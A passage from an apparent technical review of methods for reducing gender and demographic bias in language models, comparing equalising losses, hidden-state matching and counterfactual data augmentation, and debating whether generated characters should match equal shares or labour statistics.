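CamemBERT's overall score fell from 57.4 to 50.7, close to the ideal of 50, but it averages over categories that moved in opposite directions. The score for race, which the training targeted, went from 53.0 to 41.7, further from 50. Among the categories it did not target, nationality went from 62.5 to 37.9 and disability from 62.1 to 77.3.

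### Matching hidden states instead of text

Both methods compare predictions of a single word. Huang and colleagues wanted whole continuations to be equally positive, whichever group the prompt mentioned. They measured this with the distance used in the baker and accountant example, the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the gap between the two groups' shares over all cut-offs.

Suppose every text about designers scores 0.8, while half the texts about accountants score 0.8 and half score 0.2. For any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8, 100% of the designer texts and 50% of the accountant texts score above it. The shares are equal at all other cut-offs, so the distance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

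Training on this distance directly would take too much computation. In their evaluation, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. Doing the same for one pair of prompts during training would take up to 100,000 token predictions before a single update.

They therefore compared the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its predictions. At each sensitive word in the training text, such as "accountant", the program swaps in another word of the same kind and compares the states at that position. They tried two versions of the loss:

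- **Embedding version:** average the vectors from the last two layers and penalise the cosine distance between the two averages, which is zero when they point in the same direction.
- **Sentiment version:** pass both averages through a small sentiment classifier and penalise the cosine distance between the classifier's outputs.

The hidden states are only a proxy for the text that follows. The last layer determines the next word, but later words also depend on the lower layers through attention, and the loss doesn't cover those layers.

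Huang and colleagues first trained a language model with cross-entropy. They then froze it and trained the classifier on its hidden states, using sentences that a commercial tool had rated as clearly positive or negative. For the news model, they used about 29 million such sentences. Finally, they continued training the language model on texts containing sensitive words, adding the new loss, weighted by λ, to the cross-entropy.

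They did this with a 708-million-parameter model trained on news and a 257-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The attributes were occupation (29 jobs), country (10) and first name (17 male and 17 female). Only the names relate to gender, and no experiment isolated the effect of swapping "he" and "she".

Both versions made sentiment more equal for all three attributes, and a larger λ usually had a larger effect. To check that these results didn't depend on the tool that labelled the training data, Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement with a separately trained classifier and with a count of positive and negative words. The trends were similar.

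### What perplexity hid

A model that wrote the same text for every occupation would have perfectly equal sentiment. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how many continuations were relevant to the prompt, meaning that a separate network gave the two texts sufficiently similar vectors. They also counted how many mentioned the sensitive word. These are the results for occupations with the news model:

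| Training | Perplexity | Perplexity on articles with a sensitive word | Relevant continuations | Continuations mentioning the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 17.9 | 18.0 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding, λ = 10 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
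| Sentiment, λ = 100 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

With the strongest embedding penalty, perplexity rose by only 3%, from 17.9 to 18.5, but the share of relevant continuations fell by two-thirds, from 17.9% to 5.9%. With the weakest penalty, perplexity improved, probably because of the extra training, but relevance still fell by more than a quarter.

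The model had learned to ignore the sensitive word. At λ = 1,000, Huang and colleagues used the same random seed to give the model two prompts about starting a new job, one as a sheriff and one as a designer. Both continuations began with the same odd phrase about "a hiring and replication", and neither had much to do with the job.

Perplexity doesn't detect this because it averages over every word of real articles. An article about an accountant also mentions tax, clients and audits, so a model can recover the topic from the surrounding words even if it has stopped using "accountant". In a short prompt, the occupation may be the only clue. Restricting the measure to articles that contain a sensitive word didn't help, because most words in those articles are still easy to predict without it.

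At similar levels of fairness, the sentiment version kept more continuations relevant because it compares the hidden states only after the classifier has processed them. The states for "sheriff" and "designer" differ in topic, tone and much else, and the embedding loss penalises all of these differences. An ideal classifier would pass on only the tone, which would let the model keep writing about police work for the sheriff and clothes for the designer. The real classifier is not ideal, and relevance still fell by more than half at λ = 1,000, perhaps because the classifier also used the topic to predict sentiment.

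The difference is clearest for names in the Wikipedia model. At λ = 100, the share of continuations mentioning the sensitive word fell from 53.5% to 0.2% with the embedding version, but only to 49.0% with the sentiment version.

Huang and colleagues also had people rate the sentiment of 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant. The distance between the two sets of ratings fell from 0.333 for the original model to 0.056 for the sentiment version at λ = 100. With samples this small, chance would produce a distance of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so the raters found essentially no remaining difference. For Libya and Iceland, the distance fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These are only two pairs, and neither involves gender.

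### Does the same thing happen with gender?

Auto-Debias provides the most direct evidence. In *DiFair*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) collected 2,506 sentences with a gendered word blanked out. Another word, such as "sister", shows which gender is correct in 984 of them, while the other 1,522 contain no such clue. For each sentence, they measured the gap between the model's probabilities for its most likely female word and its most likely male word. The gap should be large when the sentence contains a clue and close to zero when it doesn't.

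| Version of BERT | Average gap, gender settled | Average gap, gender open |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 36.1 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 13.6 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 8.2 |

Auto-Debias narrowed the gap by 77% where the gender was open, as a debiasing method should, but also by 76% where the gender was settled. It weakened the model's preference for one gender almost equally whether that preference came from a stereotype or a fact. CDA also did harm, but less, narrowing the gap by 62% where the gender was open and by 41% where it was settled.

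Part of the narrowing reflects general damage to BERT. In the sentences with a settled gender, its first choice was a gendered word 80% of the time before Auto-Debias and 63% afterwards, a drop too small to account for most of the narrowing. The measure uses the absolute gap, so it shows whether the model favours one gender but not whether that gender is correct.

This happened even though the Auto-Debias loss covers only stereotyped words such as "receptionist". The network may have merged "he" and "she", as Qian and colleagues' model might have done.

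Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, found a similar loss of knowledge when they tested whether debiased models still knew commonsense facts that distinguish men from women. After Auto-Debias, BERT kept 58.3% of this knowledge, the lowest share of the nine methods they compared, and its StereoSet score barely improved, from 60.3 to 59.7. Every BERT score for knowledge kept is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that the test has only 48 facts, so the exact percentage means little. Chen and colleagues argue that methods of this kind fail because they treat social groups as interchangeable.

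No one appears to have run these tests on HEIMAT, but one study gives reason to expect the same problem in newer models. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B that produce stereotyped gender ("nurse" and "she") and the parts that produce factual gender ("woman" and "she"). These parts overlapped heavily. When they switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, the share of probability on the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the share on the correct answer in factual sentences also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%.

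Switching off neurons is much cruder than training with a loss, which could in principle teach a model to separate the two. But the loss has to reward that separation, and a continuation-matching loss on its own doesn't. Veloso and Schütze also point out that the change would count as a success on a test containing only stereotypes.

Models can make a related mistake without retraining. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a model that correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it when prompted to be fair.

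### Choosing the prompts where gender should not matter

Demir and colleagues applied the Jensen-Shannon loss to chat model training in October 2026. Their "Response Matching" takes an answer the model wrote to one version of a prompt and computes the next-token distribution at every position in that answer under both versions of the prompt. It adds the average divergence between the two to the reinforcement-learning loss. This extends the comparison from one word to a whole answer without sampling thousands of texts.

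The objection about pronouns applies here too. If one prompt is about a sister's fever and the other is about a brother's, good answers can give identical advice but will differ in "she" and "he", and the loss penalises that difference. Demir and colleagues therefore also tried comparing the answers' reward scores instead of their words.

Demir and colleagues also built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. The added losses apply only to pairs where it should not. The evaluation scores the other pairs separately, so a model that ignored gender everywhere would do badly on them. The researchers report that their methods reduced unwanted differences without lowering the overall quality of the answers, and that the models still adapted when gender or race was relevant.

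## How does it compare with training on gender-swapped text?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the training text but keeps the same loss. When the preceding text doesn't reveal anyone's gender, cross-entropy on swapped text has the same ideal solution as an equalising loss on the original text. CDA also preserves the association between "girl" and "actress" without a special rule. In practice, models trained with CDA often fall well short of the ideal solution, particularly when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on only a small swapped corpus.

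### The swap

A program replaces each word on a list of gendered pairs with its partner ("he" with "she", "king" with "queen") and adds the swapped copy to the original text, which doubles the data. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes a similar method, developed independently for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to.

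Because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags to turn "Her boss thanked her" into "His boss thanked him". They also leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper name, because a plain swap would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". They call the version with both adjustments "grammatical" and the plain swap "naive".

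They tested both methods on a two-layer LSTM trained on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured bias as the average gap in an occupation's log-probability between prompts such as "He is a" and "She is a".

| Training text | Bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 | 83.39 |
| With grammatical swap | 0.029 | 84.03 |
| With naive swap | 0.008 | 83.63 |

The naive swap removed 85% of the bias, but the bias was small to begin with, since a gap of 0.054 makes an occupation only about 5.5% more likely after one gender than after the other. The test also favours the naive swap, because it uses the same swap to build its prompts. The exception for names probably made the grammatical version less effective, since an encyclopaedia usually names the people it describes.

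### Ninety nurses and ten

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that" and continue with a pronoun.

| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90 | 10 |
| Swapped copy | 10 | 90 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 |

On the doubled corpus, cross-entropy is therefore lowest when "she" and "he" are equally likely, so the log-probability gap is zero.

Swapping the text and adding an equalising loss lead to exactly the same probabilities. In the earlier example, the text continues with "she" 30% of the time, "he" 5% and something else 65%. After swapping, each pronoun follows 17.5% of the time. If an equalising loss is added to training on the original text instead, it depends only on the ratio between the pronouns, so cross-entropy alone sets their total, which stays at 35%. Once the loss has made the pronouns equally likely, each again has 17.5%.

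The two methods differ when the context gives a gender. Suppose the corpus has 40 sentences in which a girl becomes a famous actress and 60 in which a boy becomes a famous actor. The swapped copy has 60 girls who become actresses and 40 boys who become actors. The combined text has 100 of each, and no girl becomes an actor. A model trained on it with cross-entropy therefore still learns to write "actress" after "girl", whereas an equalising loss at that position would push "actress" and "actor" towards equal probability.

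Both results follow from one property of the doubled corpus, which is that swapping it again changes nothing. If w′ and c′ are the swapped versions of a word w and its context c, a model that fits the corpus perfectly satisfies

p(w | c) = p(w′ | c′)

When the context is neutral, c′ is the same as c, so "she" and "he" are equally likely. When the word is neutral, w′ is the same as w, so "doctor" is as likely after "He is a" as after "She is a", which is the aim of a continuation-matching loss. When both are gendered, the rule only requires "her" after "She hurt" to be as likely as "his" after "He hurt", so CDA avoids the Jensen-Shannon loss's problem with correct pronouns.

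### Why a trained model still shows a gap

The equation describes a perfect fit, which training with cross-entropy approaches slowly. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.05, the gradient of cross-entropy on the swapped text has size 0.125 on each logit, which is the difference between each probability and their mean of 0.175. The gradient of the KL equalising loss is 0.357, nearly three times as large.

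The difference is much larger for rare words. Suppose "congressman" has a probability of 0.0003 in some context and "congresswoman" 0.00005, again a ratio of 6 to 1. The cross-entropy gradient falls to 0.000125, a thousandth of its former size. The equalising gradient is still 0.357, because it depends only on the ratio. Averaging over 223 pairs reduces it to 0.0016, which is still about 13 times the cross-entropy gradient. This helps explain the occupation bias that remained in the CDA model of Qian and colleagues.

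It also matters when the model sees the swapped text. A model such as GPT-2 has learned its associations from billions of words, and brief further training on swapped text may not undo them. In Wang and Demberg's comparison, CDA slightly raised the stereotype score of GPT-2 small. Swapping during pretraining looks more promising. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns midway through pretraining, in documents that mention stereotyped professions. The gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it then narrowed at both model sizes. It narrowed more in the 1-billion-parameter model, which was more biased to begin with.

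Errors in the word list can also leave bias in place. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so swapping "The manager said that he" gives "The manageress said that she", which adds no examples of "she" after "manager". Because "manager" counts as a male word in the list, the equation no longer requires "he" and "she" to be equally likely after it. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) criticises this pair for preserving a male reading of a word that has become neutral.

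They also object to the exception for names. Suppose that 60 of the 90 "she" sentences about nurses give the nurse's name. Those 60 stay unchanged in the copy, so the two halves together contain 120 of them. The remaining 30 "she" and 10 "he" sentences become 40 of each. The doubled corpus then has 160 sentences with "she" and 40 with "he", a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

### Swapping names and substituting text

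Hall Maudslay and colleagues address this by swapping names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent male and female first names from United States social security records and matched each male name with a female one that is about as common and about as specific to one gender. If the program paired "James" with a rare name such as "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear almost only in sentences originally about men, and the model could learn to treat it as another male name.

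They also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half and keeps only one version. This keeps the corpus the same size and avoids an oddity of doubled text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times. The genders are then only approximately balanced. If the 100 nurse sentences come from 100 different documents, substitution gives 50 with "she" on average, and usually between 45 and 55.

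The tests of these changes used word vectors, not language models. With name swapping, the purity of the male and female clusters formed by the originally most biased words fell by 49% on average. A classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of such words in the Wikipedia vectors. CDA and substitution preserved legitimate gender knowledge, as the equation predicts. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", their error rates were slightly lower than those of the original vectors. Removing the gender direction from the vectors raised the error rate on a news corpus from 9.3% to 27.1%.

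The evidence from BERT is less favourable. In the DiFair test, CDA also weakened the model's preference for one gender in sentences where another word determined the gender. A model that perfectly fitted correctly swapped text would keep this preference, so faulty swaps, unswapped names or general damage to the model may be responsible.

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) replaced the word list with a 406-million-parameter model trained on 98,583 examples of text that crowdworkers had rewritten to change a person's gender, race or age. When changing a character from a woman to a man, the model correctly rewrote "her friends cheek" as "his friends cheek", while one rule-based tool wrote "him friends cheek".

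FairBERTa is a masked language model with the same design as RoBERTa, but pretrained on rewritten text. The rewriting did not enlarge the corpus. The HolisticBias test measures how often a model gives two descriptions of people significantly different likelihoods. With 16 gigabytes of training text, the gender score was 19.9% for FairBERTa and 36.1% for RoBERTa. With 160 gigabytes, the scores were 35.7% and 40.6%. FairBERTa's average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks was within 0.4 points of RoBERTa's.

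The smaller gain on the larger corpus is unexplained. In both cases, though, the swapping was incomplete. The program picked one demographic word in each 256-token passage and rewrote only the references to the person it described, so other people in the passage kept their gender.

### Learning from a teacher's mixed predictions

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) applied swapping to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The usual loss combines cross-entropy on the text with a KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token distributions. An unmodified teacher passes on its biases through the KL term.

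Gupta and colleagues run the teacher on both the original text and its gender-swapped version, then combine the two distributions into one target for the student. They tried four operations, shown here with the invented probabilities from the continuation-matching example:

| | doctor | nurse | schoolteacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "He works as a" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After "She works as a" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
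| max: take the larger probability | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| mean: average the log-probabilities | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| expMean: average the probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| swap: use the other context (target after "He") | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The program rescales each result so that it adds up to 1. The expMean target is the same as the ideal solution for training on gender-swapped text in which the two contexts are equally common.

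These operations only make a difference after the first gendered word, because until then the original and swapped texts are identical. After "The nurse said that", the student still learns the teacher's higher probability for "she". Gupta and colleagues therefore also trained on swapped copies of the text.

Another weakness of the published formulas is that they combine each word's probability with that of the same word in the other context, without first swapping "his" and "her". After "He hurt", the mixed target therefore gives some of the probability of "his" to "her".

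The teacher was GPT-2 small, and the student was a version with 6 layers instead of 12. Both training and fine-tuning used a tenth of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. For the evaluation, the models continued 10,195 BOLD prompts about professions, in 18 groups such as healthcare and engineering. The equitability ratio is the number of texts about the less common gender divided by the number about the other, so 1 is ideal.

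| Model and training | Perplexity | Average equitability | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six-layer student** | | | |
| Ordinary distillation | 40.88 | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Mixed predictions (max) | 41.11 | 0.565 | 0.313 |
| Swapped text | 40.93 | 0.748 | 0.497 |
| Both | 41.73 | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| **GPT-2 small** | | | |
| Original | 25.17 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Mixed predictions (max) | 26.97 | 0.489 | 0.268 |
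| Swapped text, with teacher | 26.60 | 0.821 | 0.598 |
| Both | 27.61 | 0.884 | 0.687 |
| Swapped text, no teacher | 28.56 | 0.899 | 0.673 |

Most of the improvement came from the swapped text. The BOLD openings rarely state a gender, so the test mainly measures which gender the model introduces, and mixed predictions don't directly change that. On GPT-2 small, mixed predictions alone made the ratio worse. Combining them with swapped text gave a ratio of 0.884, no better than the 0.899 from plain CDA without a teacher, though perplexity was lower.

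With both changes, the student's perplexity rose by only 2%, while GPT-2 small's rose by 10%. The swaps may not account for all of that 10%, because no control model had the same further training on unswapped text. Annotators also rated texts written from 300 of the openings on a scale from 1 to 6. They preferred the original GPT-2 small, which averaged 3.01, to the version with both changes, which averaged 2.71, though Gupta and colleagues call the quality similar. The researchers didn't count mismatched pronouns, which the equitability ratio can't detect.

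The improvement did not carry over to a different task. When Gupta and colleagues used the models to identify people's professions from their biographies, the difference in accuracy between men and women stayed at about 0.1. For the six-layer model, deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the difference to 0.066.

### Rewriting the swapped sentences

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues tried to reduce the damage that CDA does to a model's command of language. They suspected that swapped sentences are too simple and too unlike the model's original training text. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in news commentary and then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each sentence with more context.

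Parihar and colleagues then remove the 30% of sentences about which the model being debiased is most uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they take several rephrasings of each sentence, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the probability spreads across the groups, which they call semantic entropy. They fine-tune the model on the remaining sentences.

| Model | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
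|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is that it damages language modelling less. Plain CDA lowered GPT-2's language-modelling score by 7.9 points, and Context-CDA lowered it by 2.2. By the coin-toss calculation, this damage alone would explain about two-thirds of plain CDA's improvement in the stereotype score, but only about 15% of Context-CDA's. For BERT, damage would explain all of plain CDA's improvement.

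Plain CDA did slightly better for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs, by about two of the 262 gender pairs. The original GPT-2 was already close to the unbiased score of 50, so the test had little bias to detect. These scores also can't be reliably compared with those from other papers. For example, the original GPT-2's language-modelling score is much lower here than in Wang and Demberg's tests.

Parihar and colleagues also looked at next-token predictions. They gave GPT-2 the part of each StereoSet gender sentence before the blank, ranked about 200 gendered words by probability, and counted the male and female words in the top 20. The most common counts were 7 male and 13 female for the original model, and 8 and 12 for both CDA and Context-CDA, although Parihar and colleagues report a more even spread for Context-CDA.

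Counting words in a top 20 is a poor measure of the size of a preference, since "she" at 30% and "he" at 5% count as one word each. Some of the sentences also start with a word such as "Girls", after which female words should be more likely.

Context-CDA lacks the exact balance that makes plain CDA attractive in theory. A rephrased sentence differs from the original in more than its gendered words, and Llama can add details that depend on the person's gender. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on rephrased but unswapped sentences, so it can't show how much of the gain in language modelling came from better-written text.

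### Data, computing cost and odd sentences

Swapping changes only sentences that contain a gendered word from its list. In Lu and colleagues' corpus, about 7,579 of the 36,718 sentences (21%) had one. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese models, the figure was 17.4%. An equalising loss can also use "The nurse left early", because it compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word after "The nurse", even though neither appears in the sentence. This makes the loss more useful for a small corpus. Swapping, however, doesn't require access to the model's logits or the training code.

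CDA doubles the text, so each pass takes roughly twice the compute, about as much as a sentence-level equalising loss. Substitution adds only the swapping, so its compute is closer to that of a word-level loss. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* reports that, for BERT, CDA with full fine-tuning took about 6 hours and 19 gigabytes of memory, while methods that train few parameters took 4 to 5 hours and 12 to 17 gigabytes. Context-CDA also requires running an 8-billion-parameter rewriter. Other models can reuse the rewritten text, but the filter has to run again for each one.

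Some swapped sentences are wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped texts by hand and found errors in 22 (4.4%), mostly male names followed by "she". A swap can also be grammatical but absurd. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives an example in which a man has hot flashes because of menopause. Even a good rewriting model can introduce historical errors. Qian, Ross and colleagues trained one that changed Queen Victoria to "King Victor", and they warn against using such text to train misinformation detectors.

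An equalising loss can make the same mistake, even though it doesn't involve generating sentences. After "The patient was going through menopause, so", the 2019 version pushes "he" and "she" towards equal probability. Wang and Demberg's rule usually avoids this.

### Evidence for combining them

There is a good theoretical case for using both methods. On swapped text, the equalising loss and the language-modelling loss agree in neutral contexts, so a large λ does not worsen predictions there and closes the gaps for rare words faster. The two losses still conflict after words such as "girl".

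Experimental support for combining the loss with CDA is thin. The combination had the lowest bias in the 2019 experiment, but that experiment used only one small LSTM, and adding the loss to CDA reduced bias in generated text by almost nothing. Wang and Demberg's objective also combines the two, but their models were trained on fewer than 14,000 swapped pairs, all after their main training. Neither experiment tested the loss on a large model trained on swapped text throughout pretraining, where CDA should leave the least bias for the loss to correct.

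## Should the target be equality or real-world proportions?

Most of the losses described so far train a model to use both genders equally often, but a KL loss can take any other proportion as its target. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation. A loss that targets labour statistics reaches zero when "she" has 20% of the combined probability of "she" and "he", which is a log-probability gap of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, instead of 0. Gradient descent can't determine which target is right, because that depends on what the text is for.

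### Current models miss both targets

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated*, asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. The benchmark could be 33.0% (the share of women among US chief executives), 49.8% (their share of the population) or 50.0% (equal categories). All six models exceeded all three, so the skew is clear whichever benchmark is used. The choice matters when a training loss has to lower the share to a particular number.

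Models also vary gender far too little within occupations. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million invented worker profiles covering 41 US occupations. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender. This wasn't always the expected gender. Gemini 2.5 made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics. Either target would require these models to mix the genders much more.

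An untouched model doesn't reproduce the real workforce either. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten chat models write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. But when the occupations were ranked from most male to most female in each model's stories, all ten rankings were closer to people's ratings of how male each job seems than to labour statistics. For Gemma 2 27B, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reported the same tendency in older models. Like OLMo 3, these models write about more women overall but still follow stereotypes about which jobs are more male, which is a reason to set the target for each occupation separately.

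### The case for equality

When a prompt asks for a story about an engineer without specifying gender, neither choice is an error, because the engineer doesn't exist. Zheng and colleagues argue that, over many such stories, the model's choices distribute the chance to be portrayed in a role. A low share of women among today's engineers is no obvious reason to give women less of that chance. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine entering it, and that role models who defy the stereotype increase motivation and confidence. Equality therefore seems right for children's stories, textbook examples and job adverts, since adverts are addressed to everyone who could apply, whoever holds such jobs now.

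The main objection to equality as a target is that an even split can be false in context. Google's Gemini image generator once drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers, and a 50/50 loss applied regardless of setting would push a language model towards describing medieval bishops as women as often as men. Balanced portrayals can also hide how unequal a profession still is.

Zheng and colleagues add that giving categories equal shares does not give people equal weight. If a model gives each of ten religions 10% of its characters, a follower of a small religion gets far more weight than a follower of a large one, and counting one religion as two denominations raises its total from 10% to about 18%. They prefer to weight every resident of the country equally, which gives each category its share of the population. For men and women in the United States, the two rules differ by only 0.2 percentage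 points, so this objection matters little in practice here.

### The case for labour statistics

Some tasks require real-world proportions. A company testing payroll software on 10,000 invented employees may need a realistic workforce, and so may a historian reconstructing a 1950s office. Shrestha and Srinivasan also mention health chatbots and precision medicine, where biological differences can make an even split wrong. The relevant proportions there are those of patients, not workers. If 90% of people with a condition are women, a half-male set of practice cases would give medical students the wrong expectations.

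The objection to using real-world proportions is that labour statistics record the results of unequal schooling, hiring and promotion, including discrimination. Zheng and colleagues point out that even accurate statistics don't show that invented characters should match them. They would accept this target only where someone has stated and defended the aim of matching the workforce. The figures also describe only one country in one year.

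Shrestha and Srinivasan also argue that matching reality would reduce false statements. This conflates answering factual questions with writing fiction. The question "What share of software developers are women?" has a correct answer whatever gender the model gives the developers in its stories. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* calls such questions descriptive and separates them from normative ones, where the right treatment depends on values. Its review of 37 papers on fairness benchmarks found none that tested whether models recognise factual differences between groups. A good model would give the correct figure, 20%, and still be able to make half its fictional developers women. Truthfulness is therefore a weak reason to match labour statistics in open-ended fiction.

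### Letting the user decide

Each target suits some uses, so one option is to leave the choice to whoever builds the application. *Who Defines Fairness* (2026) does this for image generators without retraining. The user specifies the proportions, and the program writes a separate prompt for each group. When the target was an even split, pictures of librarians and social workers, which had mostly shown women, became more mixed in gender.

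The same method works for text. Before each story, a program can choose the character's gender at random, with equal odds, and put it in the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, the proportions will be right, apart from random variation. A training loss is worth the effort mainly when nobody controls the prompts, or when characters appear in text requested for another purpose.

Letting users choose the target leaves two problems. Most people who ask for a story will not declare a target, so the developer still has to pick a default. Users can also declare a bad target, such as a world in which every manager is a man. A user's request alone does not meet the standard set by Zheng and colleagues, who want anyone who sets a target to explain whose representation counts, how the shares follow from that, and which data the numbers come from.

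### An early attempt to set the proportion

By 2020, Khalifa and colleagues had trained a model towards a chosen proportion. They started with a GPT-2 model that had been fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies and wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, and they set a target of 50%. To reach that target, their reweighting has to make each biography of a woman count about 12.5 times as much relative to the others. The trained model reached 36.7%, a little over two-thirds of the way from 7.4% to 50%.

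A gender target for the whole collection doesn't control how occupations are divided between women and men. A model could meet it by writing about actresses and male footballers. Khalifa and colleagues therefore also tried combined requirements, for example that every biography be about a scientist and half be about women. The share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, but the share about women reached only 28.8%. When the required occupation was artist, 88.6% of the biographies were about artists and 36.6% were about women.

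In a plain-language account of their work, Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) concede that reinforcement-learning methods met requirements on individual texts more fully than their own method did, but produced repetitive text.

### Training the same models towards both targets

Shrestha and Srinivasan trained separate models to match either equal proportions or US labour statistics from 2024. They used 225 occupations: 90 in which women hold at most 30% of jobs, 90 in which they hold at least 70%, and 45 in which they hold between 45% and 55%. They left out occupations between these ranges. They used 146 occupations for training, 34 for choosing settings, and the remaining 45 for testing, with three sentence templates that the model had not seen in training. They used the same gendered words throughout.

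For masked models, the score for "she" is its probability when the occupation is visible, divided by its probability when the occupation is hidden too. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.30 with "nurse" visible and 0.10 with it hidden, and "he" has 0.05 and 0.20. The ratios are 3 and 0.25, so the female share is 92%, although "she" has only 86% of the pair's actual probability. Dividing isolates what the occupation contributes, but a model can match the labour statistics on this score and still produce "she" in quite different proportions.

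With equality as the target, the loss removed nearly all the measured bias. On Shrestha and Srinivasan's scale, which is half the KL divergence, BERT-base went from 0.096 to 0.0004, equivalent to going from a 78/22 split to about 52/48. A rival method called AttenD, which evens out BERT's attention to the two words of each pair, reduced bias about as much but raised the language-modelling loss from 0.47 to 10.8. A model that guessed evenly among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would have a lower loss. Yet AttenD had kept its scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which models receive further training. Shrestha and Srinivasan's models also kept their GLUE scores, but this is therefore weak evidence that they were undamaged. The small rise in their language-modelling loss, at most 14.5%, is better evidence.

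Labour statistics were harder to match. Because the heavily male occupations started furthest from their targets, they dominated the average loss. In BERT-base, their average on the validation occupations was 0.232, against 0.038 for the heavily female ones. The "adaptive" loss divides each group's current loss by a running average of that group's past losses, so that all groups count about equally:

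adaptive loss = weight × current loss / (running average + small constant)

The weight is meant to slow down training on groups whose loss fluctuates. But with the published limits, it would exceed its minimum (0.8 for the group with the highest loss, 1.0 for the others) only if the running average were several times larger than the reported averages. In practice it must have been close to a fixed number. The small constant, at most 0.00001, can hardly have mattered either.

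The table gives the reduction in distance from the labour statistics over all test occupations, followed by the rise in language-modelling loss on GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Plain KL loss | Adaptive loss | Adaptive loss with language-modelling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.9%, +6.9% | 66.4%, +20.1% | 59.8%, +6.9% |
| BERT-base | 64.9%, +6.6% | 67.3%, +17.1% | 66.9%, +10.0% |
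| BERT-large | 60.6%, +14.9% | 59.9%, +56.3% | 64.6%, +27.8% |

Shrestha and Srinivasan summarise the reduction as 30% to 75%, depending on the group of occupations. They recommend the version in the last column, but the plain loss looks at least as good a trade-off. It comes within about four points of the best result for every model and does the least damage, or ties for the least. The adaptive loss does improve balance between the groups. In DistilBERT, its reduction for heavily female occupations was 57%, compared with 43% for the plain loss.

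### Llama starts near 50/50

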